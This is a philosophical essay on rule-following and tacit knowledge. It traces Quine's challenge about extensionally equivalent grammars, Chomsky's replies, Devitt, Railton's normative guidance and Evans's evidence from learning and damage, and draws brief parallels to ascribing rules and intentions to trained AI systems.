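# Whether behaviour can show that a system follows a rule, and what this means for ascribing intentions to AI

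## Rules, regularities and intentions

Work on rule-following in the philosophy of language and mind concerns how following a rule differs from merely behaving as the rule describes, and what evidence would let an observer tell the two apart. A driver who stops at a red light follows a rule, but a falling stone does not, even though physics describes its fall far more exactly than any highway code describes traffic.

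The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised most of the puzzles in his *Philosophical Investigations*, and W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke gave them the forms that people now debate. In 1970 Quine asked what evidence could show that one rule guides a speaker when another fits the speaker's behaviour equally well. In 1982 Kripke asked whether any fact about a person determines which rule that person follows. Artificial intelligence has since made these questions practical. Developers train a system on examples, watch what it does, and want to know whether it has learned the rule they had in mind or another rule that has given the same results so far. They also want to know what, if anything, the system is trying to do.

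### Three uses of the word "rule"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined an observer who records what drivers do at an intersection. In Slattery's retelling (*Three Concepts of Law*, 1998), the observer can soon predict that cars will almost always stop when the light turns red. He treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, much as thunder is a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop and use it to control their own cars and judge one another.

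The observer's rule, "cars stop at red", is a description. It is true or false like any other generalisation, and the equation for the falling stone is of the same sort. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, supplies a good way of recognising a description: see what has to give way when rule and behaviour disagree. If a planet strays from its predicted course, astronomers correct the prediction. If a driver goes through a red light, the police correct the driver. (Legislators do sometimes change the law instead, von Wright concedes, when it asks too much of human nature.)

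For the police, the rule is a standard for judging behaviour right or wrong. A standard need not describe what anybody does. In explaining Hart, Shapiro (2006) points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that jaywalking can be illegal in a town where everyone jaywalks. The ban stays in force because officials accept a further rule about what counts as law. Not every regularity creates a standard, either. Slattery describes a village where virtually every adult drops by the tavern on Saturday night and virtually everyone goes to church on Sunday morning. Nobody minds if a villager misses the tavern, but those who miss church without a good reason are criticised.

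A rule can also be an instruction that produces behaviour. The control box of a traffic light runs through a stored sequence that correctly describes how the lamps change. Unlike an equation that describes a stone's fall, the sequence also helps cause what it describes. But an instruction can cause a system's behaviour without being a standard for that system. When the box sticks at green, engineers call it faulty by their own standard, but it has not violated any standard of its own.

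All of these uses of "rule" apply to an ordinary driver. "Stop at red" describes what she does, helps cause it, and is the rule she would blame herself for breaking if she drove on. That is probably why we use one word for all of them, and why it is so easy to establish that one applies and assume that the others do too.

Quine distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by one. Behaviour *fits* a rule when the rule truly describes it, and a rule *guides* behaviour when it helps to produce the behaviour. (Quine also required that whoever follows the rule know it and be able to state it.) The stone's fall fits a law that does not guide it. As the control box shows, a system can be guided by a rule without having a standard, and this difference matters as soon as something goes wrong. Von Wright discusses a person who moves a chess piece against the rules. We may say that he is playing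 chess incorrectly, if he wanted to follow the rules and misunderstood them, or that he is not playing chess, if he was consistently playing by different rules. The move is the same in either case. Whether it was an error depends on which rule he was following, so an observer cannot simply count the errors first and then work out the rule.

### What an intention shares with a rule

An *intention* is a state that commits an agent to a course of action and directs what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: a person intends to finish an essay by the end of the month, types with the intention of writing its first sentence, and types intentionally. The definition used here draws on the American philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration, and serve as starting points for working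 out the means. Even a very strong desire lacks this commitment, since someone may long for a cigar all evening without ever planning to smoke one.

The orthodox view is that intention is a mental state, and this is what people have in mind when they ask whether a machine has intentions. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe reject this view. They hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little they have done so far.

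Like a rule, an intention determines in advance which acts accord with it. If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, following the rule "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 is a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is not, even before anyone has written either. Similarly, if someone intends to see Sartre's play *No Exit* at the Hopewell Theatre on Wednesday, going to the Hopewell accords with the intention and staying home to grade logic exams does not. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), which adds that beliefs and desires sort possibilities in much the same way, since, for example, the belief that the cat is on the mat is true in some circumstances and false in others.

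However, intentions are more like rules than beliefs are, because of what is at fault when there is a mismatch. If the cat is on the roof, the belief was wrong. If a woman fails to do what she intends, and has not misjudged the means or the possibilities, then in Anscombe's words "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". As in the example of the driver and the police, the behaviour needs correcting.

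The distinction between fitting and guiding also applies to intentions. A man who intends to skip breakfast may skip it because he has forgotten about breakfast. His behaviour fits his intention, but the intention did not guide it. An intention can also cause the intended behaviour in the wrong way, which philosophers call causal deviance. A man might intend to shake as a signal to his confederate, and having this intention might make him so nervous that he shakes. The intention helped to produce the shaking, yet he did not shake intentionally. "Helps to produce", in the definition of guidance above, is therefore too broad. The intention has to produce the behaviour in the right way, and there is no agreed account of what that way is. Some philosophers think the problem is hopeless, while others look for a solution in forms of control that also occur outside intentional action. The definition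 will do for most purposes, since few tests depend on accidents of this kind, but showing that a state causes some behaviour does not quite show that the state guides it.

If there were no fact about which rule a person follows, there would be a strong case that there is no fact about what she intends, since an intention, like a rule, is a matter of what would accord with it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian observed that sceptical arguments about rules rely only on features of content, that is, of what a word means or a thought is about, and not on features of whatever has the content. The arguments therefore can't be limited to language or to minds. If they work at all, they should work equally against a sentence, a brain state or a computer state, provided that it has content in the first place.

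### Too little evidence, or no fact to find

The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 as far as 10, and 3 from then on", as well as many other rules. An observer who has only the list cannot tell which rule the writer is following. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. In this form the problem is common, and the usual remedy is to wait for the next number.

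The same problem arises with intentions. In an example from Anscombe, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He has no wish to harm the people inside. A second man, who wanted them dead, might pump with exactly the same strokes. Both men have intentions, and these differ even though their movements are identical. An observer might discover the difference by stopping the pay and seeing who keeps pumping.

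Kripke's problem is whether there is any fact about which rule a person is following, rather than whether we have enough evidence to discover it. His sceptic, an imaginary opponent, grants the person perfect memory of what he has done, faultless reasoning, and access to all the facts about his mind and behaviour that could make it the case that he meant one thing and not another. If he still cannot produce a fact that makes it true that he was following one rule and not some bizarre rival, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. More evidence would not help, because she has already granted him all the evidence there could be.

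Most commentators, including Boghossian, read the argument of Kripke's sceptic as being about what facts exist, not what people can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following reads it the same way, but notes that Hannah Ginsborg disagrees.

Whether there is a fact about which rule a system follows is a separate question from whether anyone can find out, and answering one does not settle the other. If a test cannot tell two rules apart, the system may still be following one of them. A philosopher could answer Kripke's sceptic by naming a fact that fixes the rule, but this might still not help anyone find out which rule it is. Similarly, if nobody could tell from a machine's answers whether it intends to deceive, there may be no fact about whether it does, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

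### Four kinds of evidence

If there is a fact about which rule a system follows, some kinds of evidence can establish it better than others. The four kinds below run from weakest to strongest, by how many rival rules each could rule out in principle. The stronger kinds are often less reliable and take more resources to gather.

The weakest evidence is the record of what a system has done. Hart thought that an observer at an intersection who had only this record could learn what the rule requires, but would miss the fact that drivers treat it as a standard. Slattery doubts that the observer could learn even what the rule requires, except for the simplest rules. In the village tavern, Marc offers Jeanette a drink and she declines. She may be reproving his clumsy approach, she may have come to think that drinking is wrong or that she has had enough, or she may like him and be pretending not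 to. Slattery concludes that an observer must enter imaginatively into the villagers' norms before he can make sense of any of this. That seems right if the observer has only the record. The argument is less decisive if he can also find out what Jeanette does when someone else offers her a drink, or when the drink is lemonade.

Such an observer is now considering what the system would do in other circumstances. A *disposition* is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. For example, a glass is disposed to break if struck, even if no one ever strikes it. Evidence about dispositions can distinguish between rules that fit all the recorded behaviour equally well. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of the "bad man" who obeys the law only to avoid punishment. When a policeman is watching, he stops at a red light like anyone else. Shapiro stresses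 that such a person would regard himself as free to disobey if he thought he could escape the penalty, so an observer can test a driver's rule by checking whether he also stops at three in the morning with no policeman there. A driver who does is at least not following the rule "stop when someone might catch you".

Behavioural evidence has two limits. The first is that testers can try only a few of the endless circumstances in which a disposition might show itself, and they may not think of the one that matters. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gave the example of a glass, which could break in endless places, at endless times and on endless surfaces. The second limit would remain even if testers could try every case. "Add the number to itself" and "multiply the number by two" are *extensionally equivalent* rules, meaning that they give the same answer in every possible case but reach it differently.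 A system's answers to questions about doubling therefore can't show which of the two rules it follows.

One can learn more by altering or retraining the system and seeing how its behaviour changes. For example, an engineer might take a program that has learned both to add and to double, retrain it until it answers 15 to "7 + 7", and then ask it for twice 7 without further training. If it now answers 15, that is some reason to think that it doubles by adding. If it still answers 14, it probably doubles in some other way. The two rules give the same result for every number, but a system that uses one can respond differently to retraining from a system that uses the other. Because retraining might have disrupted all the program's arithmetic with 7, the engineer should also check that it can still subtract 2 from 7. A harder problem is that retraining changes the program being studied, and may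 have given it a rule that it did not follow before.

The strongest evidence comes from inspecting the system's internal workings. If the engineer looks inside the program and finds a table of doubles, or a routine that adds the number to itself, she can see what produces the answers instead of guessing from the answers.

A *behavioural test* uses only a system's inputs and outputs, including those in altered circumstances. It can therefore use evidence from the record and from changed circumstances, but not from inspection. Retraining falls in between, because the engineer reads her result off the program's answers but must first change the program, which a behavioural test does not allow. An outsider who can only put questions to an AI system is thus limited to the two weaker kinds of evidence, however many questions he asks.

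Inspecting a system's internal workings also presents problems. Programmers write ordinary programs in a language that other programmers can read, but a neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, consists of a very large collection of unlabelled numbers adjusted by training. Someone has to argue that a certain pattern among those numbers amounts to adding. Even a part that is easy to read may have no effect on what the system does. A program can contain a complete table of doubles and never use it, so to find out whether the table affects the answers, the engineer has to delete it and ask again for twice 7.

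## Quine's challenge: rules that fit and rules that guide

By 1970 the American linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers had changed what grammarians were looking for. Grammarians had previously sought any set of rules that correctly separated the sentences of a language from other strings of words. Chomsky wanted the particular rules that speakers already have in mind, even though hardly any speaker can state them. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine wrote that nobody had explained how to recognise those rules.

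Quine's example is a pair of schools in Denmark. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar that draws on the Latin grammarians, and the other from a streamlined grammar by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same infinite set of English sentences, though he admits that the real ones disagree in places. He writes that "in the end the boys all sound alike." Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers but don't guide them. According to Quine, no rules guide native speakers except a few they picked up at school.

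Quine called guiding a matter of cause and effect, and he also required that the speaker be able to state the rule. A rule can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Twenty years after leaving school, a Danish boy may still be able to recite Jespersen while speaking English entirely by habit, and it is unclear whether the rules then help to produce his sentences. Cain (2005) retells the story in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, but his boys explicitly consult their grammars as they construct sentences, which removes the doubt. Quine does not explain how a rule causes behaviour.

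The stating condition makes guidance easy to check. An inspector could not tell which school each boy had attended by listening to the boys chat in English, but he could ask a boy to state the rule about relative clauses and identify his textbook from the answer. Stating a rule is itself verbal behaviour. This check is difficult to apply to speakers who cannot state a rule when asked.

### Two ways to build a string of a's

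Suppose a language has only one letter, *a*, and its sentences are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on without end. A grammar for it can start from the symbol S, for "sentence", and give rules for replacing S until only letters remain. In one such grammar, we can replace S with *a*S or *a*. In another, we can replace S with S*a* or *a*.

| Rules | Steps from S to *aaa* | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| S → *a*S, or S → *a* | S, *a*S, *aa*S, *aaa* | *a*(*aa*) |
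| S → S*a*, or S → *a* | S, S*a*, S*aa*, *aaa* | (*aa*)*a* |

To produce a string of *n* letters, each grammar uses its first rule *n* − 1 times and its second rule once. Both therefore produce every string of *a*'s and nothing else. Two speakers who used these grammars would never disagree about which strings are allowed, whereas someone who followed Kripke's invented rule "quus", which agrees with addition for small numbers and then departs from it, would eventually give a different answer from someone who adds.

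The grammars differ in how they group the letters. In the first, the S in *a*S becomes the last two letters of *aaa*, so those letters form a unit, which linguists call a *constituent*. In the second, the S in S*a* becomes the first two letters. Linguists draw these groupings as branching trees. Quine remembered when grammarians treated trees only as a tool for producing the right set of sentences, and each drew them in his own way. On Chomsky's view, the trees are part of what the grammarian has to discover.

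Quine's illustration is a sentence "ABC", which one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, gives an English version, with two small grammars that generate exactly the same sentences. One divides "Smith sees Jones" into "Smith" and "sees Jones", as schoolbooks do, and the other divides it into "Smith sees" and "Jones". Most people who have studied grammar will feel that the schoolbook division is right. Quine wanted to know what could make it right for a speaker who has never thought about the matter.

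### Rules that speakers heed but cannot state

On Chomsky's view, native speakers are guided by rules they cannot state. This places them between the falling stone, which merely fits a law, and the Danish boys, who can recite their rules. Quine called this position the "Chomskian midpoint" and argued against it.

1. If native speakers heed unstated rules, two extensionally equivalent grammars need not be equally correct. One may be the speakers' own and the other a counterfeit.
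2. This goes beyond saying that speakers have some general habit of building sentences in a treelike way. Everyone grants the habit, because people can produce endlessly many sentences and cannot have learned each one separately.
3. The view has content only if there are real alternatives, that is, grammars that differ appreciably, generate the same sentences and are about equally manageable.
4. It makes sense to say that one of these grammars guides a speaker, and an equivalent one does not, only if the difference is somehow linked to the speaker's dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances.
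5. Dispositions to accept some strings and reject others cannot supply the link, since equivalent grammars agree about every string.
6. So anyone who believes in unstated guidance has to say which other dispositions would count, and Chomsky's school had not done so.

Quine raises the point about real alternatives while asking whether all native speakers share the same unconscious rules. Someone might argue that they must, since any rival grammar would be absurdly complicated. He replies that, in that case, the grammarian can write down the simplest grammar that works and stop there, as grammarians always did. Quine expects real alternatives to exist, because mathematicians often find quite different sets of axioms that yield the same theorems. If they do, two neighbours who speak the same English may be using different grammars. In *Word and Object* (1960), he had compared speakers of one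 language to bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, with twigs that run differently inside each one.

Quine's argument leaves open that unstated rules guide people, and he does not claim otherwise. He allows that further inquiry could convince us that one grammar is implicit in the native mind in a way that an equivalent grammar is not, though for him the conviction "would depend in part upon clarification of criteria". The argument rests mainly on the claim that guidance must be linked to dispositions. Quine concedes that a disposition to make or accept certain transformations of a sentence, or to draw certain inferences from it, could count as evidence for one grammar over its equivalent.

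He gives no worked example, but we can construct one in the language of *a*'s. Suppose its speakers have a short form in which *b* stands in for a two-letter constituent, much as "does" stands in for "sees Jones" in "Smith sees Jones and Lee does too". The grammar that groups the last two letters shortens *aaa* to *ab*, while the one that groups the first two shortens it to *ba*. If a speaker readily shortens *aaa* to *ab* and finds *ba* baffling, we have a reason to ascribe the first grammar to her. The reason is not conclusive, because an opponent could keep the other grammar and add the clumsier rule "replace the last two letters, whether or not they form a unit". The choice would then depend on simplicity and any further evidence.

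Chomsky distrusted the idea of a disposition to speak. He had written that the probability of his uttering any given sentence of English was indistinguishable from the probability of his uttering a given sentence of Japanese. This puzzled Quine, since nobody defines solubility as the probability that a thing will dissolve regardless of whether it is in water. The verbal dispositions he had in mind also belong to a particular circumstance, in which someone offers the speaker a sentence and notes whether she agrees, disagrees, hesitates or finds it bizarre. It struck him that the same linguists could doubt this fairly ordinary notion and yet believe in unconscious preferences between equivalent grammars.

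### Asking the speakers

Quine considers asking native speakers whether the real constituents of "ABC" are AB and C, and calls the suggestion unimaginative. Even if the speakers and the question were English, we would not understand the question ourselves. "We are moving in an oddly warped circle," he writes, because we wanted a test for what counts as a real constituent, and the proposed test is to ask somebody else what the real constituents are.

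Suppose nineteen out of twenty people told an interviewer that the real parts of "Smith sees Jones" are "Smith" and "sees Jones". Their agreement would need explaining, but it might reflect either a grammar they had used since childhood or what their teachers said about subjects and predicates. Quine makes the same point about questionnaires that the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss sent out, asking which expressions are synonymous. Næss reported fairly uniform results, but Quine says the laymen who answered may have agreed about synonymy or only in how they used the obscure word "synonymous".

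The psychologist S. S. Stevens spent years asking people whether one sound was twice as loud as another. He found that their answers rose regularly with physical volume, though not in proportion to it. This regularity surprised Quine, who could not say what explained it. The listeners may all have misjudged physical volume in the same way. They may have shared both an inner experience and an understanding of the phrase "twice as loud". Or they may have differed in both, with one difference cancelling out the other.

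Quine also describes an experiment that avoided the circle. Léo Apostel and his colleagues in Geneva wanted to know whether people feel a similarity among analytic sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true purely because of what their words mean. They gave their subjects several untitled lists of sentences, one of which contained only analytic ones, and asked them to sort further sentences into the lists. The subjects didn't have to understand or even hear the word "analytic". The result was at best indecisive, but the design is good, and an experimenter could study constituents the same way, by having people sort or alter sentences instead of asking for their opinion of grammar.

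Quine accepted linguists' tree diagrams of sentences because a grammar that marks the proper parts of old sentences makes it easier to write rules for new ones. For him that was reason enough to have trees, whatever goes on in speakers. The British philosopher Peter Geach had pointed out that a string of words can occur in a sentence without being a proper part of it, as "Plato was bald" does in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". Quine compared drawing trees to turning a school problem about rowing up and down a river into equations. We do that because equations are easier to solve, and nobody supposes that they lay hidden in the words.

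### Is this only a shortage of evidence?

Chomsky had criticised Quine's earlier work in 1968, and he answered the argument about equivalent grammars in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and *Rules and Representations* (1980). His main answer was that Quine had rediscovered the underdetermination found in every science. Physicists face it too, and they do not conclude that their theories describe nothing real. In Ludlow's summary, Chomsky added that linguists have much more evidence than a list of acceptable sentences. A grammar is part of a larger theory of the mind, so it has to be consistent with how children learn to speak, how people process sentences, and what they lose after brain damage. If two grammars fit all of this evidence, the linguist can prefer the simpler one, as other scientists would.

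Cain thinks this reply does not address Quine's argument. He reads Quine as claiming that no fact about a native speaker makes one of two equivalent grammars hers rather than the other, not that linguists lack conclusive evidence. Glackin, in *Against Thatcherite Linguistics*, reads him the same way and traces the argument to Quine's general view of language. For Quine, any meaning in talk of such rules comes from behaviour, so if behaviour cannot separate two sets of rules, there is no difference between them to discover.

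The 1970 paper on its own gives some support to both sides. Quine calls his difficulty a "problem of evidence", which invites Chomsky's answer. But he also asks what it would take for the claim "to make any sense", which is a different complaint. A doctor who cannot tell which of two viruses a patient has still understands what having either one consists in. Quine doubted that we understand even this much about unstated rules.

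Chomsky's list of further evidence begins to answer that doubt, whereas pointing out that all theories outrun their evidence does not. If two equivalent grammars predict that a stroke will leave a speaker making different kinds of mistake, we have begun to say what the difference between the grammars is. Quine could hardly object, because those mistakes are observable behaviour in observable circumstances.

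Quine and Chomsky would still disagree about two grammars that matched in every outward respect, including errors and response times, and differed only in the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, explains that Quine limited the evidence to behaviour a field linguist could in principle observe, because he held that all facts are physical and did not want linguists to "discover" inner meanings on top of them. Stainton sides with Chomsky and would admit evidence of any kind. Quine's restriction looks hard to defend on his own terms, since brains are physical too. Kemp (2014), in *Pushing Wittgenstein and Quine Closer Together*, points out that Quine believed science could in principle explain dispositions to speak as states of the nervous system. It is not obvious why such a state may be used to explain a disposition but not to settle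 which of two grammars a speaker is using.

Cain's own solution follows Chomsky in treating the capacity for language as a distinct component of the brain, comparable to the heart. He proposes that the causal workings of this component determine which rules a speaker's mind contains. This in effect keeps Quine's idea that guiding is a matter of cause and effect but drops the requirement that the speaker be able to state the rule. The British philosopher Gareth Evans had already turned the causal idea into a test more than twenty years before Cain wrote. Chomsky was willing to make a similar concession. When philosophers objected that people cannot *know* rules they have never heard of, he offered to say that they "cognize" them instead.

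Glackin looks to history for the missing fact. He notes that the Danish boys differ in which book they learned from. He suggests that our distant ancestors likewise learned each new construction by forming a particular rule for it, and that natural selection later favoured children who found those rules easy to learn, until some of the rules became innate. History would then determine which rules a modern speaker uses, even if nobody can recover that history. Glackin admits that this is speculation. It is enough to show that there could be a fact of the matter, which is his aim, but it doesn't help a linguist find out what the fact is.

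Quine's later remarks leave his final view unclear. In 1986 he still said that one could ascribe any of the equivalent systems to a native speaker "indifferently". In 1987 he wrote that dispositions to behave adequately determine grammaticality, though not translation. Ludlow takes this as a retreat. Glackin agrees, but notes that Quine never gave his reasons. But Quine may have meant something narrower, since dispositions could determine which sentences are grammatical without determining which rules a speaker uses to build them.

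In *Quine and Chomsky*, King (2019) says that most philosophers think Chomsky won the exchange, but argues that Chomsky did not adequately answer Quine's criticisms. This verdict seems fair to the comparison with physics, and less fair to the evidence from learning and brain damage. But King does not want linguists to abandon their grammars, and he finds a third way in the work of the philosopher Michael Devitt.

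### Rules for sentences and rules for speakers

Devitt, who titled a 2003 paper *Linguistics is Not Psychology*, starts by distinguishing an ability from what it produces. Collins's *Review of Ignorance of Language* (2006) explains that, on Devitt's view, *structure rules* govern the sentences that speakers produce, and *processing rules* govern the competence that produces them. The processing rules must "respect" the structure rules, which means that the processes inside speakers must produce sentences with the right structure but need not contain the rules that describe it.

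Devitt uses the honeybee as his model. The zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out how a bee's dance indicates where food is, and so discovered the structure rules of the dance. How the bee performs the dance is a separate question that remains open, but any answer must account for dances that follow von Frisch's rules. Devitt objects that Chomsky assumes, without enough argument, that rules true of sentences are also at work in the speaker.

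In the language of *a*'s, one speaker's brain might build strings by adding letters at the front and another's by adding them at the back. Both would produce the strings that the grammarian describes, and on Devitt's approach the grammarian could describe them without knowing which method each speaker used. Stainton reports a similar case from the philosopher Scott Soames. If a Martian with a radically different brain spoke just as we do and had the same intuitions about which sentences are grammatical, Soames would say that the Martian spoke English.

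Slezak (2007) says that Devitt is merely repeating the most persistent objection to Chomsky, which Quine and the philosopher Stephen Stich had both made by 1972. King counts the resemblance in Devitt's favour, since it means that linguists can accept Quine's criticism and carry on working. But this postpones Quine's question, because Devitt tells them what a grammar is true of, but not which rules guide a speaker. The question about "ABC" also remains, at least in part. If "Smith sees Jones" really has "sees Jones" as a part but not "Smith sees", something must make this so, and the obvious place to look is the habits of the people who use the sentence.

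According to Ludlow (2009), in *Review of Ignorance of Language*, Devitt holds that individuals do not know linguistic rules and that such rules do not govern how they process language. Yet Devitt (2023), in *Linguistic Luck*, writes that the rules of a shared language do govern, to some extent, how people express their thoughts. The two claims are compatible if a rule can govern speech by settling what counts as correct in the community, whatever causes any particular utterance. But that is a different relation from the one Quine called guiding.

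### Guidance by a standard

Quine's account of guiding doesn't require the speaker to treat the rule as a standard. A Danish boy could know Jespersen's rule, be able to state it, and use it to produce his sentences, yet not care when he got one wrong. Many philosophers think rule-following also requires *normative guidance*, in which a person takes the rule as something her own behaviour can meet or fail to meet. Ludlow makes this demand in the debate over grammar, taking it from Peter Railton's 2006 work on ethics.

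Railton compares two habits of a man called Fred. Fred validates his ticket whenever he boards the bus. If he notices that he has forgotten, he feels uncomfortable and wants to put it right, even when there is no inspector and no harm has been done. He also has a snack at about ten every morning. One day he works straight through and thinks only, "Funny, I didn't even notice." Both habits are regular, and both help to explain what Fred does. But on Railton's account only the ticket habit involves a norm, because Fred treats a lapse in it as calling for correction even when nobody would penalise him. Railton considers a stronger requirement, that Fred must judge that his act complies with the rule and do it for that reason. He rejects this because people often follow norms without forming any such belief.

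So Fred can be under normative guidance without being able to state his rule, while the indifferent Danish boy meets Quine's conditions but not Railton's. Railton's own linguistic example is of children who have learned to say "went" and then begin to "correct" it to "go-ed". They have never heard an adult say "go-ed", and nobody has scolded them for saying "went".

Ludlow extends the account to rules that only linguists have heard of. A speaker who has begun the sentence "That's the book that Bill married the woman who illustrated" may sense a problem and add "it" at the end. The result is still awkward, but less bad than stopping at "illustrated", which would break a restriction on how far a phrase can be from its verb in English. She has never heard of the restriction, and her listeners would have understood her anyway. Ludlow doubts that such a repair has to come with any particular feeling.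 He imagines a woman who validates her bus ticket without discomfort or satisfaction, simply because she judges that it is the thing to do, and he counts her as following the rule. He therefore replaces Railton's discomfort with this kind of judgement. He also allows one rule to outrank another when they conflict.

Ludlow also imagines a speaker named Michael, whose opinions closely resemble Devitt's. Michael insists that language is a social object and that he follows no inner grammar, but he corrects his sentences just as a grammar would require. Ludlow compares him to Huckleberry Finn, who thinks himself wicked for refusing to turn in the escaped slave Jim. On Railton's reading, though, Huck is acting on a moral principle that he cannot put into words.

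Self-correction is good evidence that a speaker holds herself to some standard, but much weaker evidence about which one. Suppose that, before anyone has introduced short forms with *b*, a speaker of the language of *a*'s says *aab* and then corrects it to *aaa*. Both grammars rule out *aab* and allow *aaa*, so she would have made the same correction whichever of them she was using.

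## Evidence that can favour one of two equivalent rules

Self-correction could not distinguish the two grammars for the language of *a*'s. Gareth Evans, in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), looked instead at how people acquire and lose a language. Two sets of rules can give the same result for every sentence and still lead us to expect different behaviour from a child halfway through learning the language, or from an adult who has had a stroke.

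Evans was interested in *tacit knowledge*, an internal state that contains the information in a rule and shapes behaviour even though whoever has it cannot state the rule. Unlike Quine's Danish schoolboys, the speakers he had in mind could not recite the rules they followed.

### One state for each word

Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* is a name for John and *F* means "bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986), the British philosopher Crispin Wright sets out two theories of this language. One is a list of 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other has 21 statements. Ten give what each name stands for, ten give what each predicate means, and one is a rule for combining them: a sentence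 is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. We can derive all 100 statements on the list from these 21.

A speaker who had learned the list would understand every sentence just as a speaker who had learned the dictionary would, and both would respond only to whole sentences. For Evans, the dictionary could still describe something that the list leaves out, because he treated a disposition as a real internal state that causes the behaviour. On this view, the list describes a speaker with 100 such states, one for each sentence, and the dictionary describes a speaker with 20, one for each word. In the second speaker, two states help to cause her response to each sentence, and each state helps to cause her responses to ten sentences.

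Suppose both speakers hear a new name, *k*, in the sentence *Fk*, and someone tells them that the sentence means that Mary is bald. The speaker with a state for each word can now understand nine other sentences she has never heard, including *Gk* and *Hk*. The speaker with the list has added only *Fk* to it and still has to learn those nine.

Damage would also affect them differently. If it destroys the dictionary's state for *a*, the speaker loses the ten sentences containing *a*. If it also destroys the state for *F*, the speaker loses 19 in total, because the two groups share *Fa*. Damage to the list could remove any ten sentences. If it removed ten at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate is about one in 870 billion. A neurologist who saw that pattern in a patient would have good reason to think the patient used the dictionary rather than the list.

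Neither kind of evidence is available from a healthy adult who already speaks the whole language and goes on speaking it. Something in the system has to change, as when an engineer retrains the program to see whether it doubles by adding. Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the brain would settle the matter. Wright replies that we would use the evidence from learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. Wright seems to be right, at least for now, because nobody could look at a mass of nerve cells and count the states in it without some idea of what each state was supposed to do.

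The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells a case, imagined by the philosopher Martin Davies, in which evidence from damage misleads. A speaker has memorised the list and stores it in a square memory of ten rows and ten columns, with one sentence in each cell. The cells need two kinds of nutrient, and when the supply fails, a whole row or column dies. This speaker loses all the sentences about John together, as if she had lost a word, but she has only ever had the list. Davies argued that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells, so its failure would destroy the same row whatever the row contained.

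He therefore added a test of how speakers revise what they know. The speaker is told that *Fa* is about Jack, who is bald, and that she has been confusing him with John. If she has a state for *a*, she should now take *Ga* and the other eight sentences to be about Jack too. If she has only the list, she will correct one cell and leave the rest of the row unchanged, regardless of how the nutrients flow.

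Davies also used revision to separate two kinds of dictionary. One has a separate rule for combining words. The other builds that rule into each predicate, so that the entry for *F* reads "*F* joined to a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald". The second dictionary has 20 statements instead of 21, which is presumably the "5% difference" in the title of his 1987 paper. Suppose the speaker learns, from *Fa* alone, that joining a predicate to a name describes how the thing was yesterday. She should reinterpret all 100 sentences if she has a separate rule for combining words, but only the ten that contain *F* if the rule is built into each predicate.

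The blog post discusses whether another nutrient story could defeat the test of revision, this time with a device that copies any correction along the row. Copying a correction is harder than starving the entries of a nutrient, because the device must replace John with Jack in ten entries while leaving "bald", "happy" and the rest as they were. To do that, it must pick out the part of each entry that concerns the bearer of the name. It is then hard to say what the device lacks that a state for *a* would have.

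### When a common cause is not yet a rule

Wright accepts that such evidence would be highly significant, but doubts that it supports the dictionary. Someone could keep the list of 100 sentences and add a remark about causes, such as "a single state of the brain is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*". The enlarged list would predict the same pattern of learning and loss, although the remark does not mention John or what *a* stands for. So if the aim is only to describe the causes of the speaker's responses, Wright sees no reason to prefer a theory whose statements are about meaning.

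The numbers support his suspicion. The dictionary has 21 statements, but Evans assigned the speaker only 20 states. He defined knowing a name as being disposed to interpret it correctly beside any predicate one knows, and he defined knowing a predicate in the corresponding way. Someone with those 20 dispositions can therefore already combine words, and a twenty-first state would add nothing. But the dictionary needs its rule for combining words, so its statements cannot merely describe the speaker's dispositions.

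The philosopher Alexander Miller has replied that if we require a theory to give the meanings of sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its individual statements are about. That may justify calling it a theory of meaning, but it does not mean that the speaker follows the dictionary's rules, and Evans never claimed that she did.

Evans compared a speaker's state for *a* to that of a rat that has been sick after eating a certain food and now avoids it. We might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but a person with that belief can use it in many ways. As Wright retells the example, she can avoid the food, keep it from her family, feed it to them, or take a little every day to build up resistance. The rat can only avoid the food, and the speaker's state is similarly limited, since it only helps her to understand sentences that contain *a*. Evans called such states "inferentially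 insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs", and so did not count them as beliefs.

Wright doubts that a speaker who does not believe the dictionary could still *intend* to conform to it. Someone who intends to do something can try and fail, and can look for another way when the first is blocked. But it is hard to see what would count as a misguided attempt to use *a* as a name for John by someone who has never thought about the entry for *a*.

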